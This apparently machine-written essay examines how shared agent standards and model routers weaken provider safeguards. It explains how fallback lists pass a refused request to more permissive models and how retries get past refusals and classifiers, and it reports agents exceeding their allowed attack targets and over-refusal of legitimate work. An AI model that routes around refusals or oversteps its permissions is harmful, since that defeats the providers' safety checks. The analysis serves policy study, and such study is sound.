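# Interchangeable AI models under shared agent standards: where safety can still be enforced

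## How shared standards let one model replace another

An AI agent is software in which an AI model takes a series of actions through tools to reach a goal. It might look something up, use the result to choose its next step, and repeat this until the job is done. Companies run agents that answer customers, write code, fill in forms and book appointments. Each agent depends on a model provider, the company that trains the model and sells access to it or publishes it. Most large providers set safety rules by training their models to refuse some requests and by publishing usage policies, which are contractual rules on what customers may do with the models.

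Such rules are most effective when an agent can run on only one company's model, and that has become less common. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents find and call outside tools and data. An owner whose agent uses MCP can change the model behind the agent and keep the tools. A customer turned away by one provider can then move the same agent, with its connections, to another. If switching is easy, the power to stop misuse shifts towards the organizations that maintain the standards, the catalogues that list tools, the companies that run agents, and the websites and services that agents contact. How easy it is to switch depends on how the pieces of an agent fit together.

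### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a calendar or send a message on its own. The harness, the program around the model, gives it context, carries out the actions specified in its output, and repeats these steps until the task ends. The tools are the functions the harness can run, such as a database query or a payment. The operator is the company or person that runs the system, choosing the model, connecting the tools and setting the permissions.

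Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, divide the agent more finely, into model, memory, design patterns for reasoning, tools and guardrails. They treat the bare model as stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one request to the next unless another component supplies it again. This is the main reason models can be swapped. The task history, standing instructions and permissions are usually in the operator's harness, not with the company that trained the model.

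### One repair booking

Suppose a property company runs an agent for its tenants, and a tenant writes that the boiler is leaking and asks for a visit this week. The harness has already sent a listing request to each connected MCP server (a program that offers tools or data to agents through MCP). According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, each server returns the name of every tool, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs, and the application merges these lists into one catalogue. Here, one server looks up tenancies and another books visits with a heating firm.

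The harness sends the company's instructions, the tenant's message and the catalogue to the model on the provider's machines. The model returns a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the booking server's search function and fills in a postcode and some dates. The call has no effect until the harness runs it. The harness checks the call against the company's permissions and passes it on. A larger company might also run a gateway, a checkpoint through which its agents' model and tool calls pass. Since July 2026, web requests under MCP have carried the method and the tool's name in their headers, so a gateway can authorise or route a call without parsing the message itself, according to the release notes of Model Context Protocol (2026).

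The booking server receives little more than the postcode and the dates. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the part of the specification that assigns the roles, states that the full conversation stays with the host, the application that contains the harness, and that one server cannot see into another. The server queries the heating firm's system and returns the free slots. The harness adds them to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model, which returns a second call to book Thursday at nine. The harness may pause here for the tenant's approval. The server can also reply that it needs a confirmation first. The harness then collects the answer and repeats the call with the answer attached. Once the call goes through, the heating firm accepts the booking and sends someone.

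Many parties could have prevented this visit. The tenant could have declined at the confirmation. The property company owns the harness and the gateway, so it could have blocked any step, and only it can read the whole exchange. The model provider could read everything the harness sent and could have declined to answer, but it couldn't see what the harness did with the answer. If the company reaches its models through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of several models, the router's owner could read the same text and could have dropped the request. The booking server's operator could have rejected the call because of its arguments. The heating firm could have refused the job, though it may not have been able to tell an agent's booking from a clerk's. The owner of the registry, the catalogue from which the company installed the booking server, never saw the tenant's request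 but could have removed the server months earlier.

In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) place policy control at the host, which in practice means with the operator. They add that access to tools is easy to standardise but trust is not. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol concede much the same in its specification, where they ask hosts to get the user's consent before any tool runs but acknowledge that the protocol cannot enforce this.

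### From n times m to n plus m

Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom implementation, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. If each of n models needs its own connector to each of m tools, developers have to write n × m connectors. With a shared standard, each model's side and each tool's side implements it once, for a total of n + m. Four models and 25 tools would need 100 connectors without the standard and 29 implementations with it. MCP's designers took some inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, which had standardised how development tools add support for programming languages.

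For safety, the number of connectors needed to add one more model matters more than the total. With pairwise connections, adding a fifth model or replacing one of the four requires 25 new connectors. With the standard, it requires one, and in practice often none. The "n" in the formula is a little misleading, because the host application implements MCP and the model sits behind it. An operator who keeps the application can change the model without changing the tool connections.

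The Japanese trade outlet @IT gives the same arithmetic but calls n + m an idealisation that real systems only approach. That seems right, because two models that share a format can still interpret a tool's description differently, and one may call the wrong function where the other did not. Still, adoption is widespread. The maintainers of Model Context Protocol count close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits, though this figure reflects developers' habits more than the number of agents in use, since automated builds download the same package repeatedly.

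MCP covers only the tool side, and its documentation leaves open how an application uses its model. The July 2026 release separated the protocol further from the model by deprecating sampling, a feature that let a server request a model's output through the host. According to a commentary from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the standard, the replacement is direct integration with the model providers' own interfaces.

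A shared request format and routers make the model easy to change. Many providers, along with the common programs for running open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced for its chat models. An operator can often switch models by editing an address, a key and a model name. With a router, even those edits are unnecessary, because the harness keeps sending requests to one address and the router's settings determine which model answers.

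### The provider's four levers

Against a customer who wants to do harm, a model provider has trained refusals, safety classifiers, account monitoring with bans, and contract terms.

A trained refusal is a tendency to decline harmful requests that the provider builds into the model. It works only if the request reaches that model with enough context to show the harm. It is the only safeguard that stays with the model when somebody else runs it, but it is not permanent. Wibowo and Polyzos report that fine-tuning, a round of further training, can undo a model's safety training with very few examples. Trained behaviour also differs between models, even those from the same company. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production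 safeguards, did so 48% of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra 0%. This is OpenAI's own measurement on a single test, but it does mean that an operator who swaps models also swaps the behaviour that the old provider trained in, perhaps without meaning to.

Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests or answers and can block them. They work only when the traffic passes through machines that the provider controls or that someone runs on its behalf. Instead of blocking a request outright, the provider can switch it to another model. Anthropic has described "fallbacks" in Claude Fable 5, which send a biology question that trips the safeguards to a less capable model. It has adjusted the system so that far fewer harmless questions are rerouted.

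Monitoring and bans work on patterns over time, such as one account sending a thousand individually innocent requests. They need a stable identity behind the requests and records that go back far enough, and new accounts must be somewhat hard to open. A router makes it harder to identify who is behind the requests if the provider sees only the router's account and not the customer's. Dividing the work between providers weakens the records, because each provider then holds only a fragment.

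The provider's last means of enforcement is a contract, backed by the threat of cutting off access. It works only if the provider can identify the other party and discover a breach, and if losing access would hurt that party.

An operator that is cut off from its preferred model loses V − W + s, where V is the agent's value to the operator on that model, W is its value on the best model the operator can still get, and s is the cost of switching. MCP and compatible interfaces lower s, and competition between providers raises W towards V. Both reduce the penalty for breaking a usage policy, even if the policy's wording stays the same. W also depends on the other providers' rules. If every good model comes with the same prohibition and the same enforcement, the operator can only switch to a poor model, so W is low and the threat of being cut off remains effective.

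### What still ties an agent to its model

In practice s is not zero. Operators write their instructions for a particular model and revise them until it behaves as intended, and the revisions do not always suit the next model. Harnesses have the same problem on a larger scale.

The clearest measurement comes from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model relies on its own notes to carry information forward through a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context management that OpenAI designed for its own models,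 which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the neutral Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, at different reasoning-effort settings. The gap remained when both used the maximum setting, with scores of 62.7% and 98.6%, and the adapter run cost about a third less. Across all six settings, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness and at least 96% in the Provider Adapter.

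The model appears closely tied to provider-specific code. A neutral harness makes models easy to exchange, but in this test it lowered the score by more than a third. The reasoning that the adapter carries between requests is opaque even to ARC Prize, so nobody could pass it to a rival's model halfway through a task. Tool-side state, however, has become easier to transfer. Since July 2026, an MCP server that needs to remember something between calls issues a visible handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. A replacement model can pick up that handle from the conversation.

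One reason not to make too much of the gap is that the provider may not be the only party able to close it. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, again using the provider's own features. But the makers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, say that their harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. They ran that test themselves, so it is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's. If the result holds, good engineering that anyone can copy can close the gap, and an operator could in principle get the higher performance and still be free to switch providers.

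The other is that ARC-AGI-3 is a hard case by design. Its games are long, and an agent that forgets earlier steps does badly. The boiler visit took two tool calls, so a model would probably do nearly as well on it with a generic harness. Models are likely to be close to interchangeable for short, routine work, and much less so for long tasks where the agent has to build on its own earlier reasoning. The same is presumably true of harmful uses.

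*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, using public information and correspondence with the developers. Nearly all of them rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so there are few model families to switch between. Only those three companies and the Chinese developers run their own models. Twenty of the 30 agents support MCP, though their makers often promote proprietary connectors over open MCP servers. Only nine explicitly let users choose between providers, mostly on business platforms. Some business platforms offer no such choice. The agents of HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, run only on OpenAI's models, and the system picks the model automatically.

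The sample favours big products. To be included, an agent needed heavy search traffic, a developer worth at least a billion dollars, or a developer with a recognised place in AI development. The index also leaves out specialised agents, such as those that only write code. It would mostly miss small operators who run open-weight models on their own machines, whom no provider can cut off. Among mainstream agents, though, the finding suggests that providers keep much of their power despite open standards. Three companies' rules still apply to almost every widely used agent, and an operator who leaves one of these companies will most likely move to another. The remaining alternative is open-weight models, which are less capable than the strongest closed ones.

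### Four questions

Change one thing about the repair booking. The operator now wants to ruin a rival heating firm, and its agent books forty visits to addresses where nothing is broken. Every conversation that reaches the model provider looks like the tenant's. The booking server's owner has forty well-formed calls. Only the operator, who is the culprit, and the rival firm, whose engineers are standing outside the wrong houses, are well placed to notice. Four questions bring out what has changed, and they apply just as well to an app store or an email network:

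1. Who can see the harmful request, and see enough of it to recognise the harm?
2. Who has the power to stop it?
3. How costly is it to go around that party?
4. Who answers for the harm afterwards?

A point of control is a place where someone can both see a request and stop it. How much that power helps depends on how easily the saboteur can go around it. The saboteur may be able to go around the model provider by changing one line in a settings file, but cannot go around the heating firm, because the firm is the target.

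The fourth is the least clear. Staufer and colleagues describe a chain from model provider to platform to agent builder to final deployment in which no single party bears clear responsibility. They note that HubSpot cannot anticipate every way its customers will use an agent, and that those customers cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour. An operator who changes models replaces one link in that chain, sometimes in the middle of a task.

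## Routers that pass a refused request to another model

A router can make that replacement automatically, including when a model refuses a request. The best-documented case is OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers' models through one account. By default, if a company hosting the chosen model goes down, OpenRouter tries another host of the same model. Sending the request to a different model requires a separate feature, model fallback, which the customer has to turn on.

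### The ordered list

The customer turns on fallback by sending a list of models in order of preference. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, the router tries the first model and moves to the next whenever one returns an error. These errors include downtime, a rate limit, a conversation too long for the model, and a moderation flag. The router goes through the list once, and if the last model also fails, the customer gets that model's error. The customer pays the price of the model that answered, and the response includes that model's name.

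Most of these events have nothing to do with safety, and they are presumably why most customers write a list. To an engineer, a moderation flag is another way for a request to fail. OpenRouter's article on reliability gives a remedy for each kind of failure, and when a filtered model declines, the remedy is to "try an unfiltered model".

Suppose a tenant tells the property company's agent that she has mixed two cleaning products and the bathroom smells of chlorine. The first model's safeguards wrongly block this as a request about toxic gas. The router passes it to a second model, which tells her to leave the room and get some air. A request from someone who wants to make the gas can reach the second model the same way, because the router's list only sets the order of models and doesn't check why the first one declined.

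### A block and a written refusal

The router can only react to refusals it can detect. A moderation system may reject the request, in which case the router receives a 403 ("forbidden") error. A safety classifier may instead return a successful response with a field that marks it as a refusal. Or the model may write a sentence or two declining to help, which arrives like any other answer.

The 403 error triggers a fallback to the next model. For the marked response, OpenRouter's *Errors and Debugging* says that a completed refusal "is not an error", but that OpenRouter can still try another model before returning any output, "when routing allows it". The reliability article seems to contradict this, since it lists non-error refusals among the things that do not trigger a fallback and advises customers to check the answers themselves. The article may mean only refusals in ordinary prose, which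 carry no mark for the router to act on, or it may be out of date.

OpenRouter stops trying other models once part of an answer has reached the customer, so if a classifier interrupts an answer halfway through, the router does not pass the request to another model.

Classifier blocks are also firmer than refusals the model writes itself. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites to six models and logged blocks by the providers' classifiers separately, noting that nothing the user says later in the conversation can reverse them. The models' own refusals were less consistent. When Jordan repeated the refused prompts four times, leaving out those from the harmful set, each model refused between 9 and 144 of them on some attempts but not on others.

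Classifiers are a more dependable safeguard than written refusals while the request is with the provider, but they also give a router a clear signal to send the request to another model. A written refusal is harder for a router to detect automatically, but it is still weak protection against a determined operator, who can read it and send the request to another company by hand.

### When the provider picks the substitute

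Anthropic runs its own fallback for its Claude 5 models. *Fallbacks*, a page in the manual for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, describes how it works. When a classifier declines a request, Anthropic can run the same request on another Claude model within the same call. The substitute must be on Anthropic's list of permitted models for the one that declined. If every model in the chain declines, the customer gets the final refusal. Only a classifier's decision triggers this fallback, not an outage or a rate limit on the first model.

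Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that customers can name up to three permitted substitutes or let Anthropic choose according to the policy area. The Inspect manual lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the only permitted substitute for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* also lists Opus 5, probably because Anthropic has extended the list.

Whether a refused request goes to another model depends on the policy area. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a request to Opus 5 for help writing an exploit may go to Opus 4.8, and a virology question to Opus 5.5 that could serve good or bad ends may go to Opus 5. An attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning does not go to another model. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including search results and material from connected tools, so a document that an agent fetches through an MCP server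 can trigger the switch even if the agent's owner typed nothing suspicious.

The substitutes in these cases are less capable models. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to what the model can do, so a weaker model can answer more requests. The user still gets a decent answer if the request was harmless, and a less useful one if it wasn't. Anthropic decides whether a refused request can go to another model and which models can receive it.

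Anthropic has that power only within its own service. The switch is on by default in Anthropic's apps, but companies that build on its API have to opt in. Until they do, they receive the refusal and can send the request anywhere. Customers who reach Claude through OpenRouter can use a setting with the same name as Anthropic's, but OpenRouter handles the fallback itself, so the customer's list of fallback models replaces Anthropic's.

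Anthropic also charges for some refusals, even when the model has produced no output, "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". The charge applies to requests about dangerous biology, building competing AI models, and the model's hidden reasoning. OpenRouter's reliability article, by contrast, advertises that failures are free. A customer whose request goes through three providers before it succeeds pays only for the successful answer. If OpenRouter applies that rule to refusals that Anthropic bills for, the customer doesn't pay the charge that was meant to deter them.

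### How often every model on the list refuses

Take a class of harmful requests and three models that refuse 95%, 90% and 40% of them. These figures are invented, and they assume that every refusal triggers the next model. If the models refuse independently of one another, the share that all three refuse is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.342

or about 34%. The customer gets an answer to the other 66%, although the first choice was a model that refuses nearly everything.

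The models' refusals are unlikely to be independent, because providers write similar rules and their models probably refuse similar requests. But overlap can only move the joint refusal rate between 25% and 40%. It is 25% with the least possible overlap, and 40% if the other two models refuse everything the third refuses. The joint rate can't exceed the refusal rate of the most permissive model, because any request that model answers gets an answer whatever the other two do.

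Stricter training therefore raises the joint refusal rate much less at the strict end of a list than at the permissive end. If the first provider raises its refusal rate from 95% to 99%, the joint rate rises from 34% to about 36%. If the third provider instead goes from 40% to 60%, the joint rate rises to 51%. The first provider may have put far more work into its safeguards, with almost no effect on requests that travel down the list.

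Written refusals change these figures because they keep the request from reaching the next model. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that half of each model's refusals carry a mark that the router can detect. The first model's unmarked refusals then account for 47.5% of requests, and refusals by later models bring the total refused to about 77%. The 34% figure applies if the router catches every refusal or an operator retries by hand. Even when a later model answers, the answer may be poor. If a provider withholds a model that has no real substitute, the next model on the list may be too weak to do the same damage.

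### A filter at the router

A filter that checked every request before the router chose a model would work differently, since no model on the list could undo its decision. Say such a filter blocks 80% of the harmful requests. The remaining 20% go down the list, where the three models answer 65.8% of them, so the share that gets no answer is

1 − 0.20 × 0.658 = 0.868

or about 87%, again assuming independence. Even if the filter caught only requests that the models would have refused anyway, the total could not fall below 80%. With the filter in place, the strict models at the top hardly matter: the filter and the 40% model on its own would stop 88%.

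OpenRouter already has a place for such a filter. Its guardrails can check a customer's messages for forbidden text patterns and reject a match before it reaches any model. However, the customer's own administrators write these rules, and according to OpenRouter, a guardrail has no effect until someone assigns it. A company can use guardrails to restrict what its staff send to models, much as it might use its own gateway, but an operator who means harm will not write any.

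OpenRouter's *Terms of Service*, updated in August 2026, come closer to a shared rule. OpenRouter reserves the right to block any input it finds objectionable, and the terms mention automated screening for known child sexual abuse material and malware. Under the same terms, it has no obligation to control what users send. It may cut off a customer's access to a model when that model's provider asks, but the customer can still use the other models unless OpenRouter closes the account.

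The router is also in the best position to detect a pattern, because only the router and the operator can see that one provider answered a request that another declined. A provider can still track repeat offenders within its own traffic, since OpenRouter sends a scrambled user identity to providers that require one. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, a customer that does not identify its individual users shares one identity across all of them, and a policy block that one person triggers can affect the whole account. By default, OpenRouter sorts prompts into categories and does not store them afterwards, so unless the customer has agreed to logging, the operator may be the only party with a record of the whole chain.

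OpenRouter's terms also leave most of the responsibility with the operator. Customers are responsible for choosing their models and following each provider's terms, and must cover OpenRouter's costs if someone sues over their use of the service.

### How much refusal rates differ

Measured refusal rates vary more widely than the invented range of 40% to 95%. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests many models on identical biology prompts, reports rates from 0.6% for Amazon Nova Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. A router whose list ended with any of the three models that refused least would refuse at most 0.6% of those prompts, provided it tried the next model after every refusal. However, these are chat questions, and some are legitimate research requests that a model ought to answer.

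The evidence on agents is patchier. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone on misuse tasks. GPT-5.4 at its medium setting refused the most, with its highest rates on harassment and abuse (51.3%) and online fraud (41.7%). Qwen3.5-Plus refused 2.2% of the misuse tasks at the first step. The other commercial agents mostly reacted to openly malicious instructions and seldom detected harm hidden behind an ordinary-looking action. Refusal rates were markedly higher when agents ran the whole task than when they took only the first step, because some complied at first and stopped partway. If a router switches models at that point, the second model takes over a half-finished task.

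A model that is strict on one kind of task may be lax on another. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gave harmful tasks to agents that control a computer. The Claude models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted far fewer of these tasks than the other models that control a computer directly, which attempted all of them. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) ran five trials per model on offensive-security tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. Six models refused 5% or less, compared with 13% for GPT-5.2 on the hard challenges. Those challenges asked for reconnaissance and a plan, with no actual attack, which probably explains part of the leniency. Both Claude models predate the Claude 5 classifiers.

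*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* counts a task as attempted if the agent went ahead in at least one of three runs. This works like a router that sends a refused request back to the same model up to two more times. A model that refuses 80% of the time, independently on each run, refuses all three times only 51% of the time, so repeating a request can get past a refusal even without a router.

The harness also changes the rate. Agents built on general frameworks attempted around 95% or more of the same tasks, however well the developers had trained the underlying model to refuse. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests each research agent against its own base model on 50 harmful requests, repeated three times. Several agents gave far more harmful answers than their base model and refused less often. An agent can fail to refuse and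 still produce nothing useful, so a low refusal rate does not mean an equally high rate of successful harm.

Models sometimes refuse harmful tasks for reasons unrelated to harm. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, by the reason the model gave. Some models declined only because they lacked the necessary tools. An operator could presumably remove that obstacle by connecting the tools.

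For these reasons, the joint calculation is hard to do with real numbers. The 40% applies to a model in a particular harness on a particular class of task, and a refusal rate that a provider measured in a chat window is a different figure.

### False alarms

The obvious defence of fallback is that most refused requests are legitimate, and there is good evidence that many are. In *RefusalBench*, three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of how well agents do machine-learning research, found that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the agent's own working files for untrusted code and refused to edit them, which stopped all progress. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers catch benign work in cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier blocks a request before any output, Anthropic charges for it only in areas where it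 measures few false alarms, which do not include cybersecurity.

Refusal rates from test suites need some care because some suites, as Jordan notes, collect harmless questions that look dangerous. Ordinary traffic contains fewer such questions, so its false alarm rate is surely lower, but harmful requests are also much rarer there.

Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and that the first model refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the others. These invented numbers give 950 correct refusals and 4,995 false alarms. About 84% of refusals are therefore mistakes, so the defence is right that most retries are for legitimate requests. If the router passes every refusal to the other two models in the earlier example, nearly all of the 4,995 legitimate users get an answer, but the number of harmful requests that succeed rises from 50 to 658.

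That is roughly eight legitimate users helped for each additional harmful answer. Most people would accept that ratio for insults or spam, but not for help with a dangerous pathogen, even at a thousand to one. The case for fallback therefore depends on the kind of harm, but a customer's list uses the same order of models for every kind. Anthropic's version chooses the substitute model by policy area and provides none in some areas. Verified life-science organisations can also apply for access to Anthropic's most capable models, which is another way to help legitimate users.

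Leaving the choice to the provider has its own drawback, because providers also refuse for commercial reasons. One of Anthropic's categories covers help with developing competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. Taking such a request to a rival is normal in a competitive market, and there is no obvious safety argument against it.

A filter at the router would also refuse some legitimate requests, and no second model would get a chance to answer them. At the same 0.5% false alarm rate, it would turn away about 5,000 legitimate requests in the example to stop another 526 harmful ones. This may be part of why OpenRouter's terms name known child abuse material and malware, which software can often recognise by matching files against a list, and leave the harder judgements to the models.

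## Two contract disputes: Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI and Cursor

A customer with a list of fallback models never has to argue with a provider about its rules. When they do argue, the outcome depends on the contract and on how well each side can do without the other. Two such disputes became public in 2026. The US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense, hereafter the Pentagon) rejected two limits in Anthropic's usage policy and excluded the company from its supply chain. Six months later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, an AI code editor, because it did not trust Cursor's new owner.

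### Two prohibitions in a contract

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed terms. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

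Anthropic had almost no way to check whether the Pentagon kept to this. Unlike the commercial version of Claude, Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the safeguard cannot change what the model does. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, calls the policy a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical way to enforce. With this customer, Anthropic had only two of the provider's four levers left, the model's training and the contract.

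The training caused friction once, in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. The episode was later used in court as evidence against Anthropic.

### "Any lawful use"

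In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to a law firm's alert on Mondaq, the Pentagon held that it must be free to use purchased technology for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate how it operates.

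Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who decides the cases that the law leaves open. A clause permitting every lawful use gives that decision to the buyer, whose lawyers will usually be the first to judge what is lawful. Anthropic argued that surveillance law is behind the technology, so a promise to obey the law would not settle much. Its argument about weapons concerned what the model can do, which a supplier has some claim to know better than its customer. The Pentagon can reply that it knows more about operations, and that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. Amodei publicly granted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but he still would not sell the model for these two uses.

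On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract to buy AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei. By the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

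Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The formal steps followed within days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeal court's opinion. On 3 March Hegseth determined in writing that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days (by 2 September) at the latest.

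### Two statutes, two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

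In California, Lin blocked the designation under section 3252 with a preliminary injunction in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. By then the government had given up its main argument, that Anthropic could reach into Claude through a back door after delivery. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining claim was that it could no longer trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

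Lin thought the government's own conduct was inconsistent with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel supply under the Defense Production Act, which presupposes that a product is essential. The day after the designation became final, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a contract. Officials were also still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model with strong cyber capabilities. Lin did not question the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI vendor, but she objected to the measures that went beyond that choice.

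The other case went straight to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, because Congress gave that court exclusive jurisdiction over challenges under FASCSA. In April the court declined to suspend the exclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges weighing "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference in wartime military purchasing. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

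### A trained restriction as a supply risk

Katsas's reasoning matters beyond this contract because it concerns the one safeguard that stays with a model wherever it runs. He began with the wording of FASCSA, which refers to any person rather than an adversary, and he read "manipulate" as not implying bad intent. He wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that the company's intentions were noble.

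He then applied the word to training. According to the opinion, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Anthropic admits that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" that stop it from performing certain tasks. Katsas considered this manipulation of the product's design and operation, and said the restrictions could deny the Pentagon a function it needs. Anthropic answered that it had no kill switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes the model's behaviour again with each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version for ever.

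The last question was whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the judges required only that it be reasonable and read ambiguities in the government's favour. The judges relied on the refusals at the CDC and on an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the record connect the incident to Palantir, a defence software company, and to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding, but Michael had written that it raised the question of whether the company would disable its software.

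The incident deserves more attention than it got. Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so questioning the contractors in between is one of the few ways it could learn of a breach. Here, such a question became part of the case for expelling Anthropic as a supplier, and other companies with government customers will have noticed.

Henderson read the same sentence of the statute differently. "Manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that a general word at the end of such a list takes its meaning from the words around it. On her reading, the law covers deliberate subversion and deceit, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block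 US Supply-Risk Label*. Her reading is harder to square with another item on the list, extracting data, which a supplier might do without malice. The problem with the majority's reading is its breadth. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that, on the same logic, a software company could count as a supply chain risk because it can cut off a customer for not paying, or merely because it can send out updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds the example of a logistics contractor that won't send staff into a war zone without protection.

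Taken literally, Katsas's account of training applies to every model provider, because all the large ones train their models to refuse some requests. A provider that signs an "any lawful use" clause still decides how its next version behaves, and could train in a new refusal by accident or on purpose. Anthropic differed in that it had refused to sign. Henderson concluded that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat too.

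A usage policy is strongest when every good provider imposes the same prohibition. If the ruling stands, a provider that wants government work takes a legal risk by joining the others in imposing one.

### The rehearing petition and the reach of the ban

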